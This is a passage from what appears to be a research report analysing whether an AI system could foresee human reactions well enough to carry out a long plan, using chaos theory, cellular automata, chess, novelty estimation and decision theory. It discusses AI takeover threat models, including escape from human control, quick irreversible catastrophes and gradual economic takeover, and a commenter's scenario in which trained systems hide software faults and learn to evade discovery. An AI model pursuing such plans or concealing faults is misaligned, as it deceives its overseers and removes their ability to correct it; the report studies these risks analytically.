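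Chaotic systems can still be partly predictable. After about ten days, a detailed weather simulation does worse than the historical averages for the same place, but the averages themselves remain useful. For many simple chaotic systems, a forecaster can predict the statistics of the motion but not what will happen at a given time. This supports the claim that broad features can stay predictable after the details no longer are.

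Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics fail. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. If the prices that the buying agent pays vary from day to day but keep the same average for years, the agent can budget for that average. But it may not be able to budget from old records if a new way of trading moves the average, or if the market could settle into either of two arrangements depending on which seller acts first. A novelty is likely to cause this problem when it changes how the market works.

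Some people are also very good at pinball, which makes it an awkward proof of a limit on skill. Skilled players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that returns it to the flipper. This keeps the ball away from the discs for most of the time, so they don't try to predict twelve bounces. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could outplay people in this way, or by reacting faster. Critics of the pinball argument add that control can take the place of prediction. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only need to predict the next one.

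So some plans can be reliable even in an unpredictable system, because a planner may be able to stay in the part it understands. But the pinball comparison overstates how easily a planner can do this. Pinball players learn which ramps are safe by playing thousands of games on machines whose layout doesn't change. Some machines also release extra balls once a player has used the same ramp a few times, which makes the game harder to control. People who want to stop a plan have a stronger motive than any game designer to push the planner into situations it doesn't understand.

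### Simpler rules at a larger scale

The clearest mathematical evidence that broad features can be predictable comes from cellular automata, the rows of 0s and 1s that Polhill and colleagues searched. Wolfram claimed that nobody can predict the most complex of them without running them. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replied, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, that people rarely want to know every cell. They asked whether a less detailed description of the row might follow a simpler rule.

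Their method, called coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaces each block with a single new cell. Let *P* be the recipe for turning a block into a cell, *A* the original rule and *B* the proposed simpler rule. The simpler rule is acceptable only if, for every starting row *x*,

P(A applied N times to x) = B(P(x)).

Running the detailed system for *N* steps and then blurring the result must give exactly the same picture as blurring first and running the simple rule for one step. The researchers did not accept rules that were right only most of the time.

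Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, shows how well this can work. Suppose each block of three cells is replaced by one new cell, which is 1 only if all three are 1. The blurred row then follows rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so solid runs of 1s lose one cell from each end at every step. A run of thirty will disappear in exactly 15 steps, whatever the cells around it contain. When Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, changed part of a starting row in a way that the blurring ignores, the change spread through the fine pattern without limit, but the blurred picture stayed the same.

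They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of these that swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspected that they had failed on these only because they ran out of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched blocks of up to seven cells by abandoning hopeless recipes early. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible recipes for blocks of that size. They found 56 new links between rules but none for the 16 exceptions, so nobody yet knows whether those have a larger-scale description.

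As these cases illustrate, a coarse description can be nearly as complicated as the original, or so simple that it contains almost no information. The figure of 240 out of 256 is therefore not the share of complex systems that become predictable when described coarsely enough.

| Original rule | Cells per block | Coarse rule | What somebody learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | How long solid runs of 1s will last |
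| 184, a simple model of traffic | 2 | A rule with three states | Where the road is empty, flowing or jammed |
| 110 | 6 | A rule with 63 states instead of 64 | Almost everything, but with no real simplification |
| 110 | 5 | Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 | That one five-cell pattern will not appear again |

The most important example here is rule 110, which can carry out any computation. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) cites it as a system that becomes much simpler and predictable when coarse-grained, and suggests that a predictive theory may depend only on finding the right level of description. But the simple description of rule 110 in the table is rule 0, which captures only the fact that a certain pattern never comes back. Song and Grochow found at least a dozen more families of rules that reduce to rule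 0 or its counterpart, rule 255, for the same reason. The right level of description may therefore exist but leave out everything a planner wants to know.

Goldenfeld compared the method to the physics of gases, Peter Weiss reported in Science News. Simple formulas relate a gas's temperature to its pressure, so nobody has to track each molecule. But human society is very different from the systems that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied. They knew the rule exactly, every cell obeyed it, and it never changed. They could also pick whatever blurring made the equation work, whereas a planner needs to predict particular things, such as whether a regulator will intervene. People can also react to a forecast, which the cells in rule 184 can't do. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another one.

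Unlike a planner, Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked at the whole system from outside. In *Predicting Cellular Automata*, Toole and Page had an agent predict the future state of a cell from local information alone. The agent did well with the most stable rules but could not predict most of the complex and chaotic ones. An AI system acting in a market is in much the same position, even if it sees far more than any one person.

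Coarse-graining therefore shows that a system too complex to predict in detail can still be predictable at a coarser level. But we need evidence about people to know which features of human reactions are predictable, and the historical cases later in the report provide some.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The best-known argument that planning requires foreseeing only the broad features of the future comes from chess. It grew out of a problem that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised in 1993. He wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with minds greater than their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that people can foresee more of such a future than Vinge's image suggests.

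In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either, the one that looks best to him. But he expects Kasparov to win. A belief that someone is the stronger player is a belief about how the game will end, and it can be well founded even if every move is a surprise. *Unpredictability of AI* calls this "Vingean uncertainty". The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in this position, since they could predict that it would try to win but not how.

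One commenter in *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that coins behave in the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads, so predictable results from unpredictable steps don't require intelligence. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* identifies the difference. An onlooker needs only the odds for each bounce to know that a ball in a pinball machine will end up at the bottom. Rough odds for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict his result, and the onlooker has to know that he is trying to win. His result is predictable because he corrects for whatever his opponent does, not because chance errors cancel out as they do over many coin tosses.

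This weakens the example as support for coarse foresight. An AI system with a large plan is in Kasparov's position, not the onlooker's, and Kasparov wins by answering each move after he has seen it. If he had to fix all his moves before the game, he would lose to a beginner. The onlooker can foresee his victory because they expect him to adapt, which in the survival model means a high *r*, the chance of adapting in time. The example shows that a planner can do without detailed foresight, but only if it can respond quickly and well enough to what happens.

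Confidence in the stronger player also needs a source. Chess ratings supply one. Under the usual formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. But each rating summarises many earlier games played under the same rules. An AI system about to do something without precedent has no rating for it. Its opponents can also do things that chess players cannot, such as bringing in more players, changing the rules or refusing to continue. They may start with a large advantage as well. Even a very strong player can lose to a much weaker one after giving up a queen, and people begin with control of the institutions and most of the resources that such a system would need.

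Relative strength can still help predict who will win. A side that is much better at every relevant task, has comparable resources and can respond as events unfold may win even if its opponents can surprise it. But this is no reason to believe that an AI system would meet all of these conditions.

### Ruling out the reactions that would stop a plan

A planner could try to rely on omissive predictability instead of the comparison of strength. It would have to show that no reaction, however surprising, will stop the plan.

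Listing what a plan depends on seems at first much easier than predicting reactions, because a plan can usually fail in only a few general ways. The buying agent must stop buying if the retailer runs out of money, if no seller will deal with it, or if somebody with the authority to do so switches it off. Any reaction that stops it, however original, has to bring about one of these conditions. Nobody can list everything people might do, but the planner wrote the plan and may be able to list what it depends on. This answers part of Kauffman's argument. A screwdriver may have endless uses, but somebody who wants to keep a door closed can concentrate on the lock and the hinges.

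An agent that can list the conditions for its failure must still rule them out. Suppose it knows that it will fail if every seller refuses to deal with it. To rely on omissive predictability, it must also know that *no reaction of any kind* will lead every seller to refuse. This claim covers reactions the agent hasn't listed as well as those it has, so it is stronger than a forecast of any single reaction. If a plan depends on ruling out 20 such conditions, and each judgment has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is only about 67%, assuming the errors are independent.

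Under rule 110, one unlisted event can break an exclusion that was previously certain. The excluded pattern is 01010, and a short proof shows that the rule never produces it. A cell becomes 0 only if it and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 000. The only six cells that produce the first four digits, 0101, are 111001. A seventh cell would then have to make the last digit a 0. But if that cell is 0, the final three cells read 010 and give a 1, and if it is 1, they read 011 and also give a 1.

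Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a cell can also take the value 2, which nobody has seen before. The row 1110012 ends in 012, and the records don't show what that produces. If the result is 0, the forbidden pattern appears. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the list of symbols was complete, so a single new symbol in the wrong place can make its conclusion false.

We can rule out some outcomes without knowing what anyone will invent. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests that we can still say useful things about a world dominated by AI if we work out what the laws of physics forbid. No chemist, however clever, will turn lead into gold by a chemical reaction. As a caution, the paper also reports that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the capabilities of people in the twentieth, although the two groups were biologically the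 same. Tenth-century people would have ruled out much that later happened.

Most of the exclusions the planner needs are about people, and they rely on the kinds of barrier that novel arrangements remove. The planner might reasonably infer that regulators won't issue a binding rule within a month because the law requires them to give 60 days' notice, but a legislature could change the law. Or it might reason that rival firms will never co-operate. That has been true until now, but would stop being true if somebody found a new way for them to trust each other.

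A planner can rule out reactions more reliably over shorter periods. Founding an institution within an hour is close to impossible, and people also need time to notice a problem, agree on its cause and work out what to do. A planner that can finish before any of this happens has much less to rule out than one whose plan takes ten years. How much coarse foresight can achieve therefore depends heavily on the length of the plan. The best-known argument that long-range planning will not give AI much of an advantage is also about plan length.

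### Does planning far ahead give AI an advantage?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this argument in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that it will gain much from "three-dimensional chess", meaning long strategies too intricate for people to follow. They argue that real-world systems with many interacting people are chaotic enough that, beyond some point, even the most sophisticated forecaster can do no better than simple rules of thumb, which people can use too.

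Barak and Edelman also argue that in any contest with an AI system that pursues long-term goals, people would have the help of AI systems with only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. If AI is much better than people at engineering but only a little better at long-term strategy, the firms would be fairly evenly matched. AI could escape human control, they conclude, only if systems with long-term goals were much more powerful than any with short-term goals, at least in several important areas.

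Barak and Edelman cite weather forecasting, where the advantage of complex models fades as the forecast reaches further ahead. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, where effort makes the most difference. Their other evidence comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with longer horizons reward the ability these tests measure less.

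The Swedish figures are weak support for that conclusion. Medical schools, unlike voters choosing a mayor, select people by academic results, so the difference may reflect how people get these jobs more than what the jobs require. The figures for chief executives alone point in the other direction. Their average score rises from about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest firms to about 0.6 in medium-sized firms and 0.85 in the largest, and their average pay nearly triples. Running a large firm presumably involves more people and longer plans than running a small one.

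AI Impacts proposes a more careful version of the argument, in which finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to apply them, may take great skill. The benefit of *additional* intelligence declines the further ahead one forecasts, because no forecaster can do much better than the rules of thumb allow. The gap between AI and people in long-range planning would then be smaller than many expect, but not necessarily close to zero. AI Impacts also thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete effectively with a superintelligent system, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

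Readers of the essay also objected that economic growth and technical progress, unlike the weather, don't keep returning to an average. An agent that gathers resources or improves its technology today will probably still benefit in ten years, even if it can't predict how it will use them. Barak replied that the long-run trend is a simple component that anyone can estimate, and that the rest is noise. This may well be correct about forecasting, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because two agents can forecast the same trend and differ greatly in how well they take advantage of it.

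A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay points out that an AI system would need only one long-range strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so their argument would have to rule out every such strategy. That is true, but the system would also have to rule out every reaction that could defeat its strategy, since its opponents need only one that works.

Barak and Edelman's argument counts against the idea that AI would win because of superior foresight, but it leaves open whether ordinary foresight would be enough. If everyone has to rely on rules of thumb for distant events, an AI can't count on seeing further than people do. But people have built companies and fought long wars without being able to predict the weather a month ahead. An AI with the same limited foresight might also succeed if it is faster, cheaper to run, or makes fewer mistakes in carrying out its plan.

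The most important replies described dangers that don't depend on long-range planning. One commenter imagined businesses training AI systems on the results of short tasks, such as writing software that customers like. If hiding a fault earns as good a score as fixing it, training will sometimes reward the hiding. When people later discover the deception and train against it, some systems may learn to stop and others to avoid discovery for longer. The commenter put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at 40%, but called the number a wild guess. Edelman answered that the deception would hurt the firms using these systems, so they would have reason to prevent it, as they do with dishonest employees. The commenter's scenario could happen even if AI systems plan no better than people, as long as people notice the faults too slowly or treat only the symptoms.

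### What longer tasks do and don't show

Barak and Edelman also argued that a system trained with a reward only at the end of a long series of actions will rarely succeed by trial and error, because any step may lead to a dead end. If each step has a 5% chance of doing so, only about 0.6% of attempts would survive 100 steps. They therefore expected AI to be most useful over fairly short horizons.

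Since then, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown from minutes to hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released a few months after the essay, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.) By May 2026, METR's estimate in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Any difficulty that long tasks pose for training has not kept AI systems to tasks of a few minutes.

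These results are much weaker evidence about strategic foresight. METR's tasks are mostly problems in software and technical research, with a clear goal and a way to check the result. A system can test its work, find an error and try again, with no opponent devising countermeasures in the meantime. A programming task that would take a person two days may require hundreds of correct steps but no predictions about how anyone will react. By Barak and Edelman's definition it still counts as short-term, because people can judge the finished work on its own merits. A five-minute decision about whether to cut prices and risk a price war may depend far more on foresight.

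The longer horizons do help a system carry out plans. A system that can work for days without losing track of its goal could pursue a strategy that earlier systems would have abandoned after a few steps. But a system can carry out a plan without error and still fail because of a reaction nobody expected. A test of foresight would need people or other agents who respond to the system, and would have to score how well the system predicts their responses.

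### Catastrophes that need different amounts of foresight

Whether coarse foresight is enough also depends on the kind of catastrophe. The dispute so far has mostly concerned an AI system that must carry out a long plan while people are free to react. Unforeseeable reactions protect people most in this case, because every further step gives them another chance to notice what is happening and try something that was not on the system's list. In the survival model, a 50-step plan was unlikely to succeed if every novelty was fatal and the system could not adapt, so a system with such a plan would need either very strong exclusions or a great ability to adapt.

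A catastrophe could instead be quick and irreversible. On the same assumptions, with the model's 6% chance of a novelty at each step, a two-step plan succeeds about 88% of the time. Human inventiveness would matter little, because most reactions would come too late. The system would need to predict the direct effects of its action but very little of what people do afterwards, so coarse foresight would come closest to being enough here. However, the model counts only the steps at which people can react, so a sudden event that needs years of visible preparation is still a long plan. Whether novelty protects people then depends on what they can see before the irreversible step. Defenders face the same problem as the planner, because they can't learn from the event and have to prevent it in advance.

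Other catastrophes might build up without any plan. Many AI systems could each cause a small harm while pursuing a short-term task. Businesses and governments could meanwhile come to depend on these systems until nobody can easily undo the combined effect. Antibiotic resistance has grown this way from ordinary prescriptions, although no doctor intended it. This process requires no foresight, so proving that AI systems can't foresee human reactions would offer no reassurance about it. Poor foresight could make it worse, since a system that doesn't foresee a harm has no reason to avoid it. People could still stop the build-up by inventing new rules or institutions, but there would be no single alarming event to prompt them, and those who profit from the process may resist.

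These kinds of catastrophe can also combine. In one scenario from the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, AI systems gradually take over more of the economy because each step is profitable, without any overall plan. If a system later acquired a harmful aim, AI systems would already have much of the control it needed. It would need far fewer steps than a system starting from nothing, so people would have far fewer chances to surprise it.

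## Planning for possibilities that cannot be listed

The buying agent may know from experience that its suppliers invent something new every few months, though it can't describe the arrangement they will invent next. The middle position relies on this kind of knowledge. An agent can know that its list of reactions is incomplete, estimate how often something outside the list occurs, and choose a plan that allows for it. To do this, it needs evidence about how often surprises occur and how much damage they do, and the damage is much harder to estimate.

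### Estimating how often something new turns up

Suppose the agent has records of 1,000 past reactions to large buyers, sorted into kinds, and 60 of these kinds appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next reaction will be of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once / number of observations = 60 / 1,000 = 6%.

This works because the next reaction relates to all 1,000 records in almost the same way as each record relates to the other 999. A record would have been new to somebody who had only the other 999 if none of them is of the same kind, which is true of 60 records.

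At 6% per reaction, the chance of at least one new kind among the next 20 is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. The number of kinds seen once depends partly on luck, and if it had been 50 or 70 instead of 60, the result would have been 64% or 77%. But the agent now has an estimate of how often new kinds of reaction occur, which was only an assumption in the survival model.

The mathematician Alan Turing found the idea behind the estimate while breaking codes during the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. The underlying problem is much older. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, compares it to a naturalist walking through unfamiliar country who expects to see crows and comes upon a giant panda. The naturalist seemingly could not have assigned a probability to seeing a panda, having never thought of it.

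In 1838 Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for the chance of seeing something new, which Zabell explains with an urn. The urn holds one ball for each known species, each in its own colour, and one black ball. Each coloured ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, but the black ball is returned with a ball of a new colour. After *N* draws from an urn that began with *t* colours, the chance of something new is 1 / (*N* + *t* + 1). Zabell shows that this rule is less arbitrary than it looks, because a rule of this type can be derived from beliefs about patterns that don't depend on naming the species. Someone who can't name them can still record that the fifth animal matched the second, and can still have beliefs about how common the most common species will be, and the next most common.

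But they don't settle how often the world produces something new. With 1,000 records and no species known at the start, De Morgan's rule puts the chance of novelty at about 0.1%, a sixtieth of the Good–Turing estimate for the buying agent. The two would match if the black ball were about 64 times as likely to come up as any single coloured ball. De Morgan's rule requires us to assume that weight, whereas the Good–Turing estimate is calculated from the records.

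The estimate also depends on how the records are sorted. If the agent sorts its 1,000 reactions into five broad kinds, it will have seen each kind many times, and the estimated chance of novelty is zero. If it describes every reaction in full, no two are alike and the estimate is 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes a similar effect in text, where a program that treats paraphrases as different items overestimates how much is still unseen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) includes a definition that gives a sensible way to sort for planning. It counts a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have dealt with it. By the same test, a reaction is new to the buying agent if none of its prepared responses would work.

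### Why the past rate may be the wrong rate

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) proves a limit on the absolute error of the Good–Turing estimate that holds whatever the underlying probabilities are, provided that the observations are independent. It does not limit the error relative to the true value. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method can get the estimate right in relative terms for every possible distribution, even with unlimited data. Relative error is important when novelty is rare. If every kind in a record appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, but the true chance of seeing a new kind could be one in a thousand or one in a million, which might matter a great deal to a planner with a single irreversible step to take.

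Reactions are not independent either, because people copy each other. If every new arrangement immediately attracts one imitator, the record runs A, A, B, B, C, C. Half of these reactions were new when they occurred, but the estimate is again zero because no kind appears only once. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that such clustering can leave an error that does not disappear as the record grows, and develops a different estimator for these sequences.

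The agent's own intervention causes a worse problem, because its 1,000 records describe how people reacted to earlier buyers, and it has to predict how they will react to something bigger and faster. Li and colleagues' method for telling developers when to stop testing an AI system depends on ruling this difficulty out. The method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. In a trial on records of coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this chance was below 10%. The method works because each new kind of failure found leaves fewer to find, so the chance of finding another can only fall. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the chance could change arbitrarily between observations.

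They do allow the test tasks to differ from the tasks in real use, as long as the developer knows how much more often each task occurs in one setting than in the other and the ratio has an upper limit. The buying agent could reweight its records if they contained too many cases from electronics and too few from food. It can't correct for a situation that its own arrival creates. Polhill's problem of missing data applies again here, because the records contain no such cases to give more weight to.

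Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that generate ideas, keep the ones that pass a check, and retrain on them. Retraining changes what the system generates next, so the Good–Turing estimate measures only the variety within the current batch, not how much remains to be found in the long run. The buying agent can at least keep its estimate current by using only the reactions since it entered the market. If 10 of 50 such reactions were one of a kind, the estimated chance that the next reaction is of a new kind is 20%, and at least one new kind among the next 20 is almost certain. But 50 reactions give only a rough estimate, and the agent's next large move will make them out of date too.

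Even a perfect estimate of how often novelties occur doesn't measure how much harm they do. Two markets might have the same 6% chance of novelty, even though the novelties are discount schemes in one and bans in the other. Li and colleagues score each output only as a failure or not, so their figure doesn't distinguish a trivial fault from a disaster. Past novelties are also a poor guide to how harmful future ones will be if people start looking for whatever will damage the plan most.

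*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. A United States government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a precisely described attack that has never happened. Under the proposal, the writers and underwriters would work independently and repeat the exercise, so that events keep moving from the unimagined group into the imagined one.

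Writing more scenarios does reduce unawareness, but each new discovery probably takes more attempts than the last. Avestimehr and colleagues calculate that when a few ideas come up constantly and most come up rarely, the number of attempts needed grows as a power of the number of distinct discoveries. If that power is 2, doubling the discoveries takes four times as many attempts. Scenario writers may well face the same pattern, because familiar stories keep coming up. Events they never think of still have no estimate of harm.

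### Giving a probability to "something else"

Past surprises are some grounds for assigning a probability to an entry with no description, although Shackle objected that nobody has any. Philosophers call such an entry the *catch-all hypothesis*. Its probability is still hard to revise, because Bayes' rule requires the agent to judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the buying agent hears that the regulator is hiring economists. It can judge how likely this would be if the regulator were planning a duty to disclose or a limit on order size, but not if the regulator were planning "something else". The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the named hypotheses with each other, which removes the catch-all from the calculation. The agent then learns which named rule has become more likely than the others, but not how likely any of them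 is.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when a new possibility is added to the list, the probabilities of the old ones should all shrink by the same factor. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which evidence eliminates some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest grow by the same factor. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, then included an entry for "none of the above" to represent an agent that expects its list to grow.

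Suppose the buying agent has ruled out a ban and assigns the probabilities in the second column below to the regulator's possible next rules. It then learns of a possibility it had never considered, a licence for buying agents, and assigns it a probability of 6%. The figures are invented.

| Regulator's next rule | Before | After, if fewer surprises seem left | After, if as many seem left | After, if more seem left |
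|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | 45% | 45% | 42% | 39.5% |
| Limit on order size | 27% | 27% | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| Human signature | 18% | 18% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Licence (new) | not listed | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Something else | 10% | 4% | 10% | 15% |

The three old rules stay in the proportion 5:3:2 throughout, but the agent's estimate of how much it still doesn't know can vary. Karni and Vierø give examples of discoveries that lower this estimate and discoveries that raise it. Each region that explorers mapped left less of the Earth unknown, while the discovery of the structure of DNA revealed how much more there was to learn. In the Good–Turing setting the estimate can't rise, because finding a new kind never raises the chance of finding another. A licence for buying agents might easily raise it, if the licence creates a trade in licences and firms that advise on getting them.

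The theory doesn't determine whether the licence should get 6%, or how much probability "something else" should keep afterwards. The rule about proportions also has a serious problem, which the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). A new possibility can count against some old ones more than others. Suppose the agent thought the disclosure rule more likely than a limit on order size because the regulator was hiring economists. It then realises that the regulator might be planning to publish a price index, which would explain the hiring just as well. The disclosure rule should now become less likely relative to the limit, so the proportions should change.

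To choose between plans, the agent also has to decide how good or bad "something else" would be. Karni and Vierø illustrate this with two medicines. The old one has a long record without unexpected side effects, while the new one did better in trials but may have effects that nobody has thought of. Suppose the old medicine succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails, while the new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% and has an unforeseen effect 10%. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen effect *u*, the old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1*u*. A patient should take the new one unless *u* is below −1. A patient who thinks the new medicine is more likely to succeed but still takes the old one must be giving some weight to effects that nobody can describe.

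So an agent can make consistent choices about things it can't describe. But in this theory *u* represents the agent's fear or excitement about the unknown and doesn't come from evidence. Two planners with the same records could choose opposite plans, and both would be rational under the theory.

Simon Grant and John Quiggin, two of the economists behind *Ambiguity and awareness*, argued in 2013 that someone whom events have often surprised can infer by induction that more surprises will come, even if nothing in their present picture of the world shows where from. Their later model, which Karni and Vierø summarise, assigns no probabilities to surprises. It ranks any option open to unfavourable surprises below every option free of surprises, however good the first option is otherwise. This avoids inventing a number, but a planner who followed the rule would give up an excellent plan for a poor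 one because of a remote possibility of an unfavourable surprise.

Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn which situations are likely to surprise them. An experienced traveller expects more surprises in a new country than at home, and packs accordingly. This may be more useful for planning than a single overall rate of surprise, because the agent can choose a plan that keeps to familiar situations where possible. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to decisions with long horizons, where new possibilities may keep appearing.

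*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* rejects the whole approach because true possibilities always lie outside an observer's knowledge and "cannot enter within any estimation". It is right that an observer cannot know what these possibilities will be, but someone can still count how often they appear. The objection is stronger if that rate is unstable, as it may be when the agent's own actions drive the innovation.

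### When only the payoffs matter

In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that unforeseen events may matter less than they seem to. Economists had often explained gaps in contracts by saying that the parties couldn't describe in advance everything that might happen. Maskin and Tirole replied that the parties don't need to describe the events if they can foresee the possible payoffs (what each side stands to gain or lose) and how likely each one is.

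Suppose the retailer wants a supplier to make a product next year, but neither can describe the design yet. They know that the right design will be worth 100 to the retailer and will cost the supplier either 60 or 80. They can sign a contract now that leaves the design blank and links the price to the cost. Next year, when both can describe the design and see the true cost, the supplier announces the cost. If it falsely announces 80 to get a higher price, the retailer can challenge it. The supplier then pays a fine and receives an offer to deliver at a price of 70, which is worth accepting only if the true cost is 60. If the supplier accepts, its announcement was false. If it refuses, the challenge was unfounded and the retailer pays a fine too. Since a false claim or a false challenge would cost money, neither side makes one. A court that knows nothing about designs or costs can enforce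 the contract, because it only has to check what the parties announced and accepted.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Both sides must know the range of payoffs and the probabilities, later observe the true payoffs, and be able to describe the event once it has happened. Their tastes must also stay the same as they become aware of new things, an assumption that Karni and Vierø find in nearly all work on the subject. In the simplest version, the parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate. Oliver Hart and John Moore, and separately Ilya Segal, showed that without this commitment a contract may do little better than no contract when there are many possible designs. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later found that mechanisms of this type can break down if each side has even slight doubts about what the other knows.

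Planners can sometimes estimate payoffs from experience without knowing the events that will produce them. A retailer that has commissioned a hundred products knows roughly what they cost, although each was different. But these estimates rely on past records, and a reaction that changes the market could cause a loss larger than any recorded.

The result supports coarse foresight for an AI system with a large plan only where the people affected are willing to make an agreement with it. Suppliers have reason to sign a contract, and to describe events honestly afterwards, because they share in the gains. People who want to stop the plan have no such agreement with the system, so knowing how much it would lose if they succeeded doesn't help it deal with them.

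### Plans that need few predictions

A planner can also choose a plan that works under many different reactions, most simply by keeping reserves. If each step has a 6% chance of novelty, a 20-step plan will meet three or fewer new kinds of reaction about 97% of the time. The buying agent could therefore set aside enough to absorb three surprises without knowing what they will be, although it must still guess what a typical surprise costs. But money in reserve earns little, and goods in a warehouse take up space. Reserves of one kind may also be useless against a surprise of another kind, as money would be if a new law forbade the purchase.

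Another way is to take steps that the planner can undo. The buying agent might sign monthly contracts instead of a three-year contract that is 5% cheaper. If a bad surprise would turn that 5% gain into a loss of 40%, the monthly contracts are the better choice only if the chance of such a surprise exceeds 5/45, or about 11%. Whether a step is reversible may depend on how people react. If a supplier closes its factory after losing the agent's orders, the agent can't go back to it.

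*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, is a more systematic method. Analysts run a proposed plan through thousands of simulated futures without first deciding which are likely. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, change it to handle them, and run it again. They often judge a plan by its *regret*, the difference between its result and the best result that any available plan would have achieved in the same future.

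For example, suppose that buying everything in bulk would earn 100 if suppliers stay calm but 10 if they organise. A mixture of large and small orders would earn 80 or 50 in those two cases, and small orders alone would earn 50 or 55. Bulk buying has a regret of up to 45, small orders up to 50, and the mixture only up to 20, so a planner who wants to limit regret chooses the mixture. The planner then gives up 20 if suppliers stay calm, and the analysis takes time. The simulations also contain only the variables that somebody put into them, so a plan that succeeds in ten thousand simulated futures can still fail in a real one that depends on something else.

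*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a mathematical theory for agents that are too small to hold a complete model of the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that gives a probability to everything it might observe, and its guarantees generally require one of its hypotheses to be true. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. It might hold, for instance, that prices will rise by at most 10% for goods with many sellers, and have no opinion about the rest. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a whole set *K* of probability distributions, all those that agree with it. Leaving out some refinements that keep the agent consistent as it learns, the agent chooses the plan π with the best worst case:

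maximise over π the minimum, over all *P* in *K*, of the expected value of π under *P*.

If what the hypothesis specifies is correct, the agent gets at least this value on average, whatever happens in the part it leaves open. That part can include reactions nobody has listed, but a reaction that breaks the rule about prices removes the guarantee, just as a new symbol removed the proof about rule 110. Caution also makes the agent pass up gains that depend on anything outside its partial model. If that model is so vague that every plan could end in ruin, the worst cases are all equal and the agent has no reason to choose one plan over another. Learning results in this theory usually assume that the agent can recover from early mistakes, which an irreversible step would prevent.

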